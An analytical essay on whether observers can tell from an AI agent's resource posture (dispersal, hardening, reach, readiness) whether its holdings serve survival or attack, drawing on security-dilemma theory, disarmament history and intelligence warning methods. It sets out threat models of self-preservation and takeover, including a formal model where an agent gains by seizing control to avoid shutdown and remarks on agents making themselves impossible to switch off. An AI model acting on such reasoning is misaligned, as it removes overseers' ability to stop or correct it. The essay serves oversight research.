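# Can the arrangement of an AI agent's resources show whether they are meant for defence or attack?

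## What is being judged, and why arrangement might matter

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through many steps, choosing most of them itself. It may rent servers, spend money, draw power or start more copies of itself. Compute (processing power and the hardware that supplies it), money, energy, network access and general-purpose machines are called *general resources* because they serve almost any goal. An agent's *holdings* are all the general resources it controls, whether owned or rented.

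An agent can use large holdings to keep running when someone tries to shut it down, or to attack systems that belong to other people. An observer with only a list of assets has little basis for predicting which. The question is whether she can predict better by looking at how the assets are arranged. *Composition* is what the holdings consist of and in what proportions. *Posture* is how the agent places, protects and connects them, and how ready it keeps them. Suppose two agents have the same composition but different postures. Each controls a thousand identical servers. One has put fifty in each of twenty data centres, with a full copy of its data at every site. The other has all thousand in one hall, idle, with fast links into other firms' networks.

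Diplomats argued over the same question about armies at the disarmament conferences between the world wars. Nobody appears to have published a test of it on AI agents' resources. Any answer for AI therefore relies on a good deal of inference from military and computer-security cases, theory, and scattered records of how AI systems have behaved.

### Why agents with different goals gather the same things

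The idea goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which describes "drives", meaning tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers counteract them. His example, in the transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess machine whose only goal is to win games. The machine can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost every goal, including winning at chess.

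Bostrom (2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A modest final goal does not guarantee that an agent will use few resources. An agent that must make 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to check repeatedly that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent will continue if it gives up nothing to get the resources and has no better use for them. An agent that cares only about one small region could likewise use distant resources to build ever stronger defences around it. Bostrom added that an agent may not bother to acquire resources that are hard to get. He also thought that nobody yet fully understood the strategic complications that arise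 when an agent may face rivals of similar power.

Philosophers have since questioned whether a resource's usefulness shows that an agent will pursue it, let alone how far the agent will go to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposes that an agent's desires are random and finds biases towards certain kinds of choice, such as those that leave less to chance. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, grants the thesis some truth but doubts its predictive value, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its goals. He expects the thesis to predict better for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute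 power.

A judge who wants to know what an agent's purpose is, given that it has gathered resources, can leave most of this dispute open. If Bostrom is right, the gathering is very weak evidence, because nearly every capable agent would do it. If Thorstad is right, gathering is less automatic, but a moderate amount is still weak evidence, just as wanting a salary is weak evidence that someone wants to rule the world, because most people want a salary. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a piece of evidence. Here it is the probability of the evidence if the agent's purpose is offensive, divided by its probability if the purpose is defensive. With invented figures, if 95 in 100 offensive agents and 90 in 100 defensive ones would hold a large stock of compute, the ratio is about 1.06, and learning of the stock should hardly change the judge's mind.

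### The security dilemma

Even an agent that gathers resources purely for protection may give others cause for alarm. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that among states, which have no authority above them to enforce promises, many of the means by which one state makes itself safer make others less safe. A householder can bar the windows without threatening anyone, but before the First World War, a British navy large enough to keep the country's shipping lanes open was also large enough to raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany's fleet was an anti-British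 instrument, but the British often overlooked how vulnerable German colonies and trade were to the British fleet.

How hard the dilemma bites depends on two things. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, that is, which of them is easier and cheaper. The other is *distinguishability*, how far the means of defence differ observably from the means of attack. An advantage for the defence only eases the dilemma, in Jervis's view, whereas a clear difference between the two postures "comes close to abolishing it", because a state can then protect itself with things that threaten nobody. He crosses the two variables to get four situations:

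| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors; crises easily become wars | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often find compatible policies |
| **Postures differ** | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can arm differently and others get warning | Safest case: aggressors give notice by the posture they adopt |

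When offensive and defensive postures look alike but defence has the advantage, Jervis accepts that the amount of arms a state buys can be evidence of its intentions, even though the kind of arms cannot. This evidence can easily mislead, because a state that is only frightened also buys more than it needs, and others who mistake it for an aggressor will frighten it further.

It is not yet clear which of these situations AI agents would face. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if offensive cyber capabilities grow without matching growth in defence, coercion between AI systems could become easier, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. That would put them on the dangerous side of the table, where a judge most needs defensive and offensive postures to differ.

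### Fungible assets and the hypothesis

Some delegates to the interwar conferences doubted that anyone could tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it one is looking at, and the French foreign minister concluded that one could only inquire into the owner's intentions. Sir John Simon, for Britain, replied that even if the boundary is blurred, there are clear cases on either side. Jervis largely sides with Simon, because some military objects have their purpose built into them. For example, although a fortress can shelter an attacking army, it cannot occupy anyone else's territory.

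General resources are fungible, so they have almost no built-in purpose. The same server can store a backup in the morning and probe someone else's network for weaknesses in the afternoon, and money can pay for either. An observer can learn a good deal about an army from its composition, but it seems she would learn much less about an agent this way and would have to look at its posture to tell defence from attack. This is an inference from the nature of the assets, and nobody has measured how much an observer could still learn from composition.

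Fungibility also gives others less time to respond. Jervis lists early warning as one benefit of distinguishable postures, because a state has to build and deploy offensive weapons before it can use them, and this nearly always takes long enough for others to respond. For an agent, the equivalent is *conversion time*, which is how long it takes to turn a defensive arrangement into one fit for attack. *Warning time* is the time between an observer noticing the conversion and the attack itself. Suppose conversion takes six hours and the observer checks once a day. The agent could then convert and attack between checks, leaving her no warning.

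The hypothesis under test is that posture still differs by purpose. Hardened and dispersed holdings fit survival, while concentrated, far-reaching and quickly deployable holdings fit attack. *Hardening* makes each asset more difficult to destroy, seize or switch off, and *dispersal* spreads assets so that no single loss removes most of them. *Reach* is the ability to use assets on systems or places that others control. *Readiness* is the share of holdings that the agent can switch to a new task within a stated time. A *cue* is any observable feature of composition or posture that is more likely under one purpose than the other.

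The link between survival and dispersal comes directly from the theory. Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a self-protecting system will harden itself physically, store its data redundantly and guard against intrusion. It will also scatter its data and copies across different places, because damage is usually local. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom derives an attacking posture in the same way, and that part of the hypothesis borrows from military judgements about mobility, range and surprise.

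Hardening alone doesn't show that an agent's purpose is defensive, since attackers want protection too. Hitler built a line of forts, as the French did. An agent with offensive aims might also use *imitation*, adopting the arrangement that a defensive agent would choose. To tell the two apart, a judge would need a *separating signal*, an action that agents with one purpose will take and agents with the other will not.

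### Capability, arrangement and intention

Asking what an agent's resources are for combines three questions about what the resources could do, what their arrangement suits them to do, and what their holder intends. People easily treat an answer to one as an answer to another. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. He had gone straight from capability to intention. The Japanese spokesman at the London naval conference of 1930 did much the same when the United States refused Japan a 70 percent ratio in heavy cruisers and insisted on 60 percent. He said that the lower ratio made an American attack possible, and that the Japanese would suspect the Americans of wanting to keep it possible.

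A state can also arrange its forces for attack when its aim is defensive. In 1799 the Directory, France's government, took the offensive against the opposing coalition, although according to an account that Jervis quotes, it wanted only to keep what the Revolution had already won. An observer would have been right to call the French posture offensive but wrong to infer greed. That mistake would have mattered to a neighbour that could offer France another route to safety, since a frightened France might have accepted the offer instead of attacking. Knowing France's motive would have been of little use to a neighbour with no such offer to make, because the French army was coming in either case.

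The way an agent's resources are arranged most directly shows what they are suited to do. Conclusions about what the agent intends need further premises, and whether AI agents have intentions at all is open to challenge. Thorstad notes that many arguments in this field assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise for them, which may not be obvious. Here, "intention" can mean only the aim that best predicts what the agent will do next with its resources.

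### Five purposes

A judge has at least five purposes to tell apart, so a division into defence and attack is too coarse. The simplest purpose is survival. An agent that only wants to keep running may harden, disperse or hide its resources. Omohundro (2007), writing on self-improving systems, counts hiding resources among defensive strategies, so secrecy alone does not point to attack.

Deterrence by threat of retaliation is also protective, but it requires the means to hurt someone. Jervis gives the example of missile submarines, which can survive a first strike and destroy the other side's cities in return. When neither side can shield its cities, such a force helps preserve the status quo. Omohundro describes an equivalent for AI, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent could give itself a preference for retribution, even when retaliating would leave it worse off, and reveal that preference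 so that others believe the threat. A deterrent posture would combine hardening with reach, and the simple hypothesis doesn't account for that combination.

Attack for gain needs little explanation. Other parties have resources, and theft or domination is one way to get them. Attack out of fear is harder to recognise, because the attacker would have preferred to be left alone. "Fear" is shorthand here for a calculation that waiting costs more than striking. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works the calculation out for an agent that humans might shut down. The agent earns a reward *r* at every step while it runs, and it values each step at a fraction *γ* of the one before. Humans shut it down with probability *p* per step. It can seize control at once for a one-off cost *C*, after which nobody can stop it. Its gain from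 confrontation is

$$\Delta = \left(\frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - C\right) - \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With *γ* at 0.99 and *p* at 0.01, the bracket comes to 99*r* − *C* and the peaceful alternative to about 50*r*, so the agent gains from confrontation whenever *C* is less than about 49 steps' reward. If *p* is zero, the gain becomes −*r* − *C*, a loss, so this agent has no reason to attack unless someone might switch it off. Saklakov adds that if both parties know that Δ is zero or more, no stable peace exists, because a human who foresees the takeover will shut the agent down first. In the formula, a higher chance of shutdown also makes confrontation more attractive, so this is the security dilemma again. The model exaggerates the temptation by assuming that a takeover always succeeds, and it assumes that the overseer knows more about the agent's incentives than a real judge would.

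The last purpose is ordinary efficiency. Omohundro expects a rational system to shift resources among its parts until an extra unit would add the same value in any of them, whether or not the system has enemies. Such a system might well put its servers in one place because power is cheap there, and keep them ready for new work because idle hardware is wasteful. Under the hypothesis, both choices would look like preparation for attack.

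### Who is judging

The judge may be a human overseer, such as someone at a regulator or at the company that runs the agent, with access to the agent's records and perhaps the power to stop it. The judge may instead work for an infrastructure provider, such as a cloud company or a power utility, that sees only the part of the agent's resources on its own premises. Or the judge may be another AI agent that competes for the same resources and watches from outside.

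These judges differ in how long they can safely wait. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear and still stop him. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then, so it had to attend to every disturbance. An overseer with a working off switch and clean backups is in roughly Britain's position, while a small agent whose servers a rival can reach is closer to Austria's.

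There is a little evidence on how AI systems judge one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight simulated nations. All five models tested escalated in some form, and arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions. The models were playing governments rather than guarding their own servers, but the result gives some reason to expect a rival agent to judge hastily.

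## Choosing cues from how a force is built

An observer who has time can begin with features that change slowly, such as forts, railways and heavy guns. These take years to build, so a state can't rebuild its army the day before it marches. They can show her what the army's planners expected it to do, but not whether it will attack tonight. Military writers have argued for about a century over which of these features separate an attacking force from a defending one.

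### What a defender could do without

Jervis describes a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep others out of a state's territory without being able to enter theirs. Immobile things fit this description best. A committee of military experts at an interwar disarmament conference judged that arms can be used only to defend a state's own territory if they cannot move under their own power, or can move only after a long delay. Forts, fixed guns and systems that warn of an attack qualify. So does Russia's choice of a different railway gauge, since an invader's trains cannot run on it. Yet in 1932 the Germans called the French forts offensive, because forts right on a frontier can shelter an army as it gathers to cross.

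Some forces can move but fight badly away from home, and Jervis treats them as immobile in effect. Guerrillas depend on help from civilians, who are likely to give it only against a foreign invader. Feudal armies gathered slowly and disbanded when their short term of service ended, so they were useless for conquest. This form of the cue probably matters more for AI than the fort does, because an agent can often move a program to another data centre within minutes. An agent's servers could still be immobile in effect if they needed keys or data held at its own sites, because they would be of little use anywhere else. Conversely, Jervis says that guerrilla warfare would favour the attacker if it were easy to export and it took ten defenders to destroy each guerrilla. Software that can copy itself onto other people's machines is uncomfortably close to that case.

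Short range is a weaker cue than immobility because short-range fighters and anti-aircraft missiles can protect advancing troops, as Egypt's air defences did in 1973. Still, they cannot reach deep into enemy territory, and Jervis thinks the United States and Israel would have been more alarmed if the Soviet Union had given Egypt long-range aircraft instead. On a computer network, a machine's reach depends on its connections and permissions and hardly at all on distance, so the closest equivalent of a short-range force would be a group of servers that cannot open a connection to anyone else's systems.

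The interwar delegates agreed on little, but most accepted that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to a state planning an attack, because attackers need them to break through fortifications. Defenders can use tanks too. The strategist Bernard Brodie argued that a concentrated French armoured reserve could have cut off the German thrust through the Ardennes in 1940 and turned it into a disaster. Jervis agrees, but points out that France needed tanks only because Germany had them, while Germany would have needed them even if France had none, since it had no other way through the French lines.

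A judge can ask the same question about any asset: would the holder still need it if nobody else had one? The answer can depend on the holder's surroundings, as it does with tools for breaking into computer systems. A defender wants these tools to find the holes in its own network before an intruder does. It would not need them if there were no intruders, but there are, so possession of the tools alone is weak evidence of what they are for.

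Jervis thinks weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and he sees the same principle behind laws against concealed weapons. A mid-nineteenth-century Philadelphia newspaper declared dirks and sword canes fit only for attack. Secrecy alone does not make a weapon offensive. A missile submarine hides to survive, and its missiles still work after the enemy learns that they exist, whereas the owner of a sword cane loses most of his advantage once his opponent knows about the blade. For an agent, the closest match to the sword cane may be a stock of software flaws that nobody else has found, because each flaw loses its value when the target's owner learns of it and repairs it.

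States also look at transport, since a road or railway that no trade could pay for suggests a military purpose. In 1906 Russia protested about British activities in a district of Persia, and the British replied that the district could matter to Russia only if it wanted to attack the Indian frontier or make Britain fear an attack. A British army memorandum of 1903, quoted by Jervis, shows the weakness of this reasoning. It describes a British railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, as a considerable defensive advantage and a Russian railway to the same place as a considerable offensive one. It does not mention the possibility that neither side might build. A rival agent acting as judge could easily make the same mistake about a fast link into a third party's network.

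The last cue is a force larger than defence requires, which the Japanese relied on in 1930 and Chamberlain in 1939. The Japanese had some reason for alarm, because American naval officers agreed that a ratio of ten to six would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters. But to use this cue, a judge has to know how much defence requires. States that want insurance against the worst case buy far more than a likely war would require, and Jervis thinks the desire for such insurance can explain even an extremely large stock of missiles. States also tend to underestimate how much they menace others, so they see no reason for a neighbour's arms except aggression.

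Quantity looks like the weakest of these cues for AI agents. An army facing known neighbours has some upper limit to what it needs, but there is no limit to what the agent in Bostrom's example needs to keep checking its 32 paperclips.

### Why aggressors build forts and peaceful states buy tanks

An aggressor may build defences before it acquires offensive arms, to guard one frontier while it attacks across another, or in case the war goes badly. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realise that France could not enter German territory, and they would begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies. Although the forts were fixed in place, they made Germany more dangerous to Central Europe.

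Peaceful states, for their part, sometimes want offensive arms, and Jervis gives three conditions under which they do:

- Attack has so great an advantage that protection by defensive forces would cost too much.
- The state may have to retake territory that it loses at the start of a war. It might need only a few offensive weapons for this, and might be able to wait until war seems likely before buying them.
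- The state must be ready to take the offensive, either because the enemy will make peace only if it loses territory or because the state has promised to attack if the enemy makes war on a third party.

After the American Civil War, many American naval officers believed that only destroying an opponent's commerce would make that opponent accept terms.

All three conditions could hold for an AI agent. If attacking computer systems takes far fewer resources than defending them, an agent that fears attack may prepare to strike first. An agent that has lost servers to an intruder needs a way to recover them, and one that protects clients may need tools that work on systems outside its own network. A judge who finds offensive means should therefore check these explanations before treating them as evidence of an offensive purpose.

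### From Geneva to the treaty on conventional forces

Governments have tried to write such cues into law. The World Disarmament Conference, which met in Geneva in 1932, pursued "qualitative disarmament". *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness* (Biddle, 1989), a review of military theory, describes the aim of this policy as abolishing, reducing or handing to a world police force the kinds of arms that are more useful for attack than for defence. President Roosevelt told the conference in a 1933 message that if all nations gave up the weapons that make a successful attack possible, every country's defences would become impregnable.

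The Geneva conference ended without a treaty. Jervis treats the time delegates spent sorting weapons into offensive and defensive types as some evidence that the task was hopeless. Biddle notes a rival account in which the sorting was workable and political disputes caused the failure. The outcome at Geneva therefore does not settle whether the cues are useful.

In the 1980s several European writers accepted that a defender needs some heavy weapons and looked for a way to make those weapons useless abroad. Lutz Unterseher and a study group in Bonn produced the most developed design, called confidence-building defence. *Nonoffensive Defense and the Transformation of US Defense Posture* (Conetta, 1995) compares it to a spider in its web. The fixed part of the web consists of sensors, communications, supplies and prepared positions in home territory. Light infantry, engineers, artillery and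 missile units work within it to find the invader, slow him down and give cover to the spiders, which are a small number of armoured and mechanised units. The spiders then destroy the invader or drive him out. With the web's support, a few heavy units are enough, but they lose most of their offensive power as soon as they leave it.

Unterseher's principle was to separate the ability to travel long distances from the ability to attack. The light units can move quickly across the country to reinforce the web where it is thin. Conetta suggests that they could also help another country, with its consent, by joining the web there. They could hardly attack anyone without a web and its spiders.

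He concedes that no practical design gives up offensive power altogether. The spiders could still raid across a border, though at great risk and with poor results. If one side is much stronger, perhaps by five to one or more, or if several states combine against one, the remaining offensive power may be enough for a successful attack with limited aims. He also says that no restructuring would give Estonia a robust defence against a determined Russian incursion.

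This design is relevant to AI agents because it does not rely on the force's composition. A tank is the same inside the web or outside it, just as a server is the same whatever it is connected to. An agent could likewise hold powerful general-purpose machines that work only within its own protected network, and an observer could see this from how the machines are connected. But an agent may be able to copy its network's software to new machines elsewhere, whereas an army cannot carry its buried cables and supply dumps over the frontier. The cue would be reliable only if the machines depended on something hard to copy, such as a physical device that stores the keys.

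The ideas behind the design influenced Andrei Kokoshin, an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its forces in Europe, and that it would withdraw tank divisions and units equipped to cross rivers under fire from Eastern Europe. The following month, 23 states agreed on the terms for talks about conventional forces in Europe. Biddle records that the terms gave priority to eliminating the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action. The resulting 1990 treaty limits tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles that lay bridges.

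Negotiators cared about bridging vehicles, even though these are not weapons, because an invader must expect to find the bridges ahead destroyed, and his tanks need another way across the rivers. A defender also needs some bridging vehicles, since counterattacks have to cross rivers too, which is a reason to limit them rather than ban them. Similar reasoning might help in judging AI agents. An agent may control thousands of servers that could serve any purpose, and a handful of stolen passwords or accounts inside other firms' systems without which the servers could reach nobody. The passwords and accounts would probably be better evidence than the servers of whether the agent's resources are meant for attack.

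### When protection looks like attack

Nuclear weapons reversed part of this reasoning. Jervis explains that when neither side can protect its cities, weapons that threaten civilians are defensive, although most statesmen between the world wars considered them offensive. Destroying the other side's cities would lead to the destruction of one's own, so a state can credibly threaten it only in response to an attack on itself or its closest allies. A state that could shield its own population, or destroy the other side's missiles on the ground, would no longer have to fear retaliation and could start making demands.

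Jervis therefore classes the hardening of missile silos as purely defensive, because it protects the means of retaliation without making a first strike easier. He classes city defences and highly accurate warheads as mainly offensive. Some arms controllers followed this reasoning and opposed anti-missile systems around cities but favoured the same systems around missile fields.

The missiles themselves were harder to classify. A state could use a land-based missile to destroy a city in retaliation or to destroy another missile in a first strike, so an observer could infer little from the number a state held. In 1978, Jervis thought submarine-launched missiles were more informative. They were probably not accurate enough to destroy many military targets, and they were not the main way to find and sink other submarines. A state that wanted to disarm its enemy would need anti-submarine forces,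 and a peaceful state could show good faith by doing without them.

But he adds that a peaceful state may also study anti-submarine warfare to learn what its own submarines face, and may need anti-submarine forces to protect its shipping. He says the distinction also weakens if leaders believe that a limited nuclear war is possible, or that the side with more missiles will get its way in a crisis. In either case, a state concerned with its own safety would want much the same force as an aggressor.

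City defences and the German forts of 1936 affect a neighbour in the same way, because both remove the harm that would have made their holder hesitate to attack. Someone judging an AI agent therefore cannot count hardening as a defensive cue until she knows what the agent is hardening itself against. If an agent encrypts its backups and locks its server rooms against thieves, its overseers can still stop it as easily as before. An agent that makes itself impossible to switch off may want only to survive, but it has also removed a restraint on anything else it might want to do.

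### The case against classifying

The political scientist Jack Levy reviewed the academic literature on the balance between offence and defence and found it too vague to be useful. Scholars had defined the balance in several ways, some of them contradictory, and rarely built on one another's work. Biddle quotes him and adds examples. If a tank is a tracked, armoured vehicle with a turret and a gun of about 75 millimetres, the category includes both the T-34, the main Soviet tank of the Second World War, and the BMP, which armies usually call an infantry fighting vehicle. Artillery scores well on firepower if an analyst measures it by the weight of munitions fired, but tanks do if she measures it by the chance of a kill with each shot. Some definitions are circular. If a theorist measures offensiveness by speed of advance, and then calls a weapon defensive because it slows an advance, no evidence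 could prove him wrong.

Others object that how an army uses its equipment matters more than what equipment it has. General John Galvin, then NATO's supreme commander in Europe, told a congressional panel that defending takes the same abilities as attacking. He would not call the Soviet army offensive merely because it had many tanks. He wanted to know what it did with them, where it put their supplies, what its doctrine was and what its exercises revealed about its plans. Jonathan Dean, who took the other side before the same panel, wanted NATO to make deep cuts in the weapons with which an army can seize territory and rely more on infantry, short-range rockets, obstacles and minefields. He said equal numbers of tanks would not reassure anyone, because two equal forces with the same offensive weapons could make each other very nervous. Albrecht von Müller, a German advocate of defensive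 restructuring, made a similar point with the example of two cowboys in a showdown, who each have every reason to shoot first even though they have the same number of guns.

Galvin's objection weakens the hypothesis about AI agents less than it seems to. He rejected an inventory as evidence, but at least two of the things he asked for instead, where supplies are kept and how exercises are conducted, are aspects of posture that an observer can see. General resources have even less built-in purpose than tanks, so his advice should apply more strongly to them.

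Jonathan Shimshoni raised a problem that also affects posture. He argued that a defensive campaign may consist of many small attacks, and an offensive one may rely on defence in some places. Clausewitz had already called a wholly passive defence absurd, because he thought the strength of defence lay in the counterattack. So when a judge sees an agent disable an intruder's server, that small attack may be part of a larger defence.

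There is also a mathematical argument that links attack with concentration. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester considered two forces, *R* red soldiers and *B* blue ones, who can all see and shoot one another. If each red soldier kills at a rate *r* and each blue soldier at a rate *b*, then

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -rR, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -bB$$

The sides are evenly matched when *rR*² equals *bB*². Because the numbers are squared, a force outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective. With equally good soldiers, a larger red force that fights to the finish has √(*R*² − *B*²) survivors. Suppose each side starts with 100 soldiers. If they all meet at once, neither side wins. If red can catch blue in two separate groups of 50, red has about 87 soldiers left after the first fight and about 71 after the second. An attacker can usually arrange this more easily than a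 defender because the attacker picks the time and place.

Biddle finds the equations most useful for understanding small local fights, because they leave out retreat and much else, and attempts to check them against real battles have been inconclusive. Applying them to AI raises a further doubt. Lanchester's argument is about concentrating force on a target. An army usually has to gather in one place to do this, because soldiers have to be near what they shoot at. But machines scattered over thirty countries can flood one company's network with traffic at the same moment. An agent with offensive aims could thus keep its holdings dispersed, gaining protection without losing much striking power. If so, the hypothesised link between attack and concentrated holdings is weaker for AI agents than for armies.

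A more recent critic, Blagden (2021), doubts that posture can reveal intentions at all. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* sets out two objections made by "offensive realists", theorists who expect states to seek as much power as they can get. They object that an aggressive state can imitate a defensive one, and that a state can switch forces from defence to attack. Unlike these theorists, Blagden thinks the balance between attack and defence matters, because it helps to determine whether a state that already has a motive for aggression decides to act on it. But he agrees with them that posture is not a reliable signal of peaceful intent.

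Switching is a bigger concern when judging AI agents than when judging armies, because general resources can easily be moved from one use to another. Even so, a cue that is far from reliable can still be useful. For example, nobody should rely solely on a cue with a likelihood ratio of three (an invented figure), but it would shift a sensible judge's estimate.

A judge seldom needs a sharp definition. Jervis quotes the view that people can compare a weapon's uses and see whether the offensive ones predominate, even though nobody can settle its absolute character. Someone deciding which of two armies is better built for invasion has little need to settle whether a BMP is a tank. Similarly, a judge can compare how an agent's resources are arranged with those of other agents doing similar work, or with the same agent's arrangement six months earlier.

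Military history can suggest which cues to look for and when to distrust them, but it does not supply likelihood ratios for them. Jervis thinks that for most of the time between the Franco-Prussian War and the First World War, nobody could have told strategies and weapons for holding territory from those for taking it. He also thinks navies and tactical air forces are hard to classify in any period. Biddle found no theory in the literature that its supporters had stated clearly enough to disprove.

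### The cues and the conditions they need

Most of the conditions in this table come from counterexamples in the military cases. The equivalents for AI agents are inferences that nobody has tested.

| Cue | Points towards | Condition | Possible equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immobility, or dependence on home ground | Defence | The holder cannot easily move or copy what the assets depend on, and the assets do not shelter an attacking force | Servers that work only with keys stored in devices at the agent's own sites |
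| Short range | Defence | Likely targets lie out of range, and the assets do not cover the advance of others | Servers that cannot open connections to outside systems |
| Hardening | Defence | Others can still restrain the holder | Protection against thieves that leaves the overseer's off switch working |
| Means of breaching barriers | Attack | The holder would need them even if nobody else had them, and counterattack does not explain them | Accounts and passwords for other firms' systems |
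| Dependence on surprise | Attack | The asset loses its value once the target knows of it | A stock of undisclosed software flaws |
| Transport links with no commercial value | Attack | The judge knows the holder's ordinary business and would judge her own links in the same way | A fast link to another network that carries none of the agent's normal work |
| Quantity beyond defensive need | Attack | Defensive need has a known upper limit, and neither fear nor insurance explains the excess | Compute far above what the agent's task and backups require |

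## Choosing cues from how a force is made ready

To judge whether an army will attack next week, an observer needs features that change within days. She can watch where units move, how much fuel and ammunition they collect, whether field hospitals join them, how their communications change, and whether commanders cancel leave. Intelligence services call this "indications and warning" analysis.

### How warning analysts work

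Cynthia Grabo specialised in warning for the American government from 1949 until she retired in 1980. Her book *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo 2002) sets out the method she taught, with many examples from the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968.

An analyst starts with an indicator list, which sets out what a country is likely to do before it goes to war. Some items come from logic, since any attacker must move and supply its forces. Others come from the country's military doctrine or from how it prepared for an earlier war. As reports arrive, she enters each in a chronology under the date the event happened, because steps that seemed unrelated may turn out to have begun in the same week. She then asks whether each report fits preparation for war, continued peace, something in between, or none of these.

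Grabo did not think the list could replace judgement, and wrote that ticking off items "has never produced warning, and it never will". Even a major crisis produces only a small fraction of the actions on a long list, and intelligence services detect only some of those.

Forward movement is the most obvious cue, but analysts can be slow to accept it. In the summer of 1950, American intelligence received many reports of Chinese troops moving north towards Manchuria, which borders Korea. The specialists who kept the official record of foreign units would not move a unit on their map until they had identified it. They did not accept that parts of six Chinese armies were in Manchuria until around 1 October. Grabo estimates that this standard of proof delayed the warning by at least six weeks. China launched its major offensive in Korea in late November.

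Supplies are often better evidence than troops. In 1968 the Soviet army took trucks and drivers from civilian work at the height of the harvest to carry stores to forward bases for the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Grabo thought that the troops around the country might, with some difficulty, have been explained as a way to put pressure on its government, but she could conceive of no need for the supplies except an invasion. The order in which troops and supplies move can also help show when an attack might come. In 1945 Japanese intelligence watched Soviet trains bring forces to the Far East for about six months. By late July the trains carried almost nothing except supplies and support troops. The Japanese concluded that the combat forces were in place and that an attack could come at any time after 1 August, and the Soviets attacked on 8 August.

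Medical support may be the part of an army's supplies that differs most between peace and war. An army about to fight needs far more drugs, surgeons and field hospitals, and its country may have to collect much more blood. Some purchases can also suggest where the army is going. Anti-malarial drugs, for example, suggest a region with malaria.

Communications and leave are easier to fake. Planning for war produces heavy traffic between headquarters, but an attacker can keep up ordinary radio traffic from the barracks while the units leave under radio silence. A real alert usually stops routine training and brings troops back to their bases, so a week with little activity can be a bad sign. An alert usually cancels leave too, but Israel gave leave to several thousand soldiers on the weekend before it attacked Egypt in June 1967.

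### Why costly and perishable preparations count for more

A government that only wants to frighten its neighbour can easily do so by issuing threats, putting some units on alert or moving a few regiments. Grabo argues that it will rarely call up half a million reservists or take resources away from consumers just for show. Troop counts are weaker evidence than such measures because the troops exist anyway, and the same divisions can be used for an exercise, a threat or an invasion.

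Suppose that 95 in 100 governments planning an invasion would mass troops at the border, and that 60 in 100 bluffing governments would too. The likelihood ratio for massed troops is then about 1.6. If 70 in 100 of the invaders but only 5 in 100 of the bluffers would also take trucks from the harvest, the ratio for the trucks is 14. These figures are invented, but they show why an analyst might learn more from a shortage of farm trucks than from another division at the border.

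Perishable preparations also set a deadline. Refrigerated red blood cells keep for about six weeks, so a government that moves blood to the front in January must use it, replace it or throw it away by mid-March. Ammunition keeps much longer. In May 1968, more than three months before the invasion, one Soviet regiment near Czechoslovakia reportedly received its basic load of ammunition and then had to give it back.

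The cost and perishability of what a country prepares help to tell serious preparation from bluff. They are much less useful for telling attack from defence, because a country that expects an invasion will also requisition trucks and send blood to its army. Grabo accepts that expensive preparations may be defensive.

For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent may be rented computing capacity, because hours that the agent pays for but doesn't use can't be saved for later. Nobody has tested the inference, but keeping a thousand rented servers idle suggests that the agent expects to need them soon, though it may need them to defend against an intruder.

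### Egypt, 1973

In the spring of 1973 Egyptian forces gathered near the Suez Canal, across from the Israeli troops occupying Sinai. Israeli military intelligence thought war unlikely, but the government raised military readiness and called up some reservists at considerable expense. No attack came. Egypt kept holding exercises, and repeatedly called up reservists and released them.

At the end of September, Egypt again massed forces along the canal under cover of another exercise, while Syria massed troops opposite the Golan Heights. Israeli intelligence still considered war unlikely, and American intelligence largely agreed. On 4 and 5 October, the families of Soviet advisers hurriedly left both countries. Israel raised its alert but did not call up its reserves in strength until the morning of 6 October, after a secret source warned that war would begin that day. Egypt and Syria attacked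 at about 2 p.m. An official American post-mortem, quoted in Batchelder's *Combating Surprise*, called the agencies' analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

The army had often massed for exercises and dispersed without attacking, so it was reasonable to treat another massing as weaker evidence of attack. But only the usual features of an exercise should have been discounted, and the hurried departure of Soviet families was not one of them.

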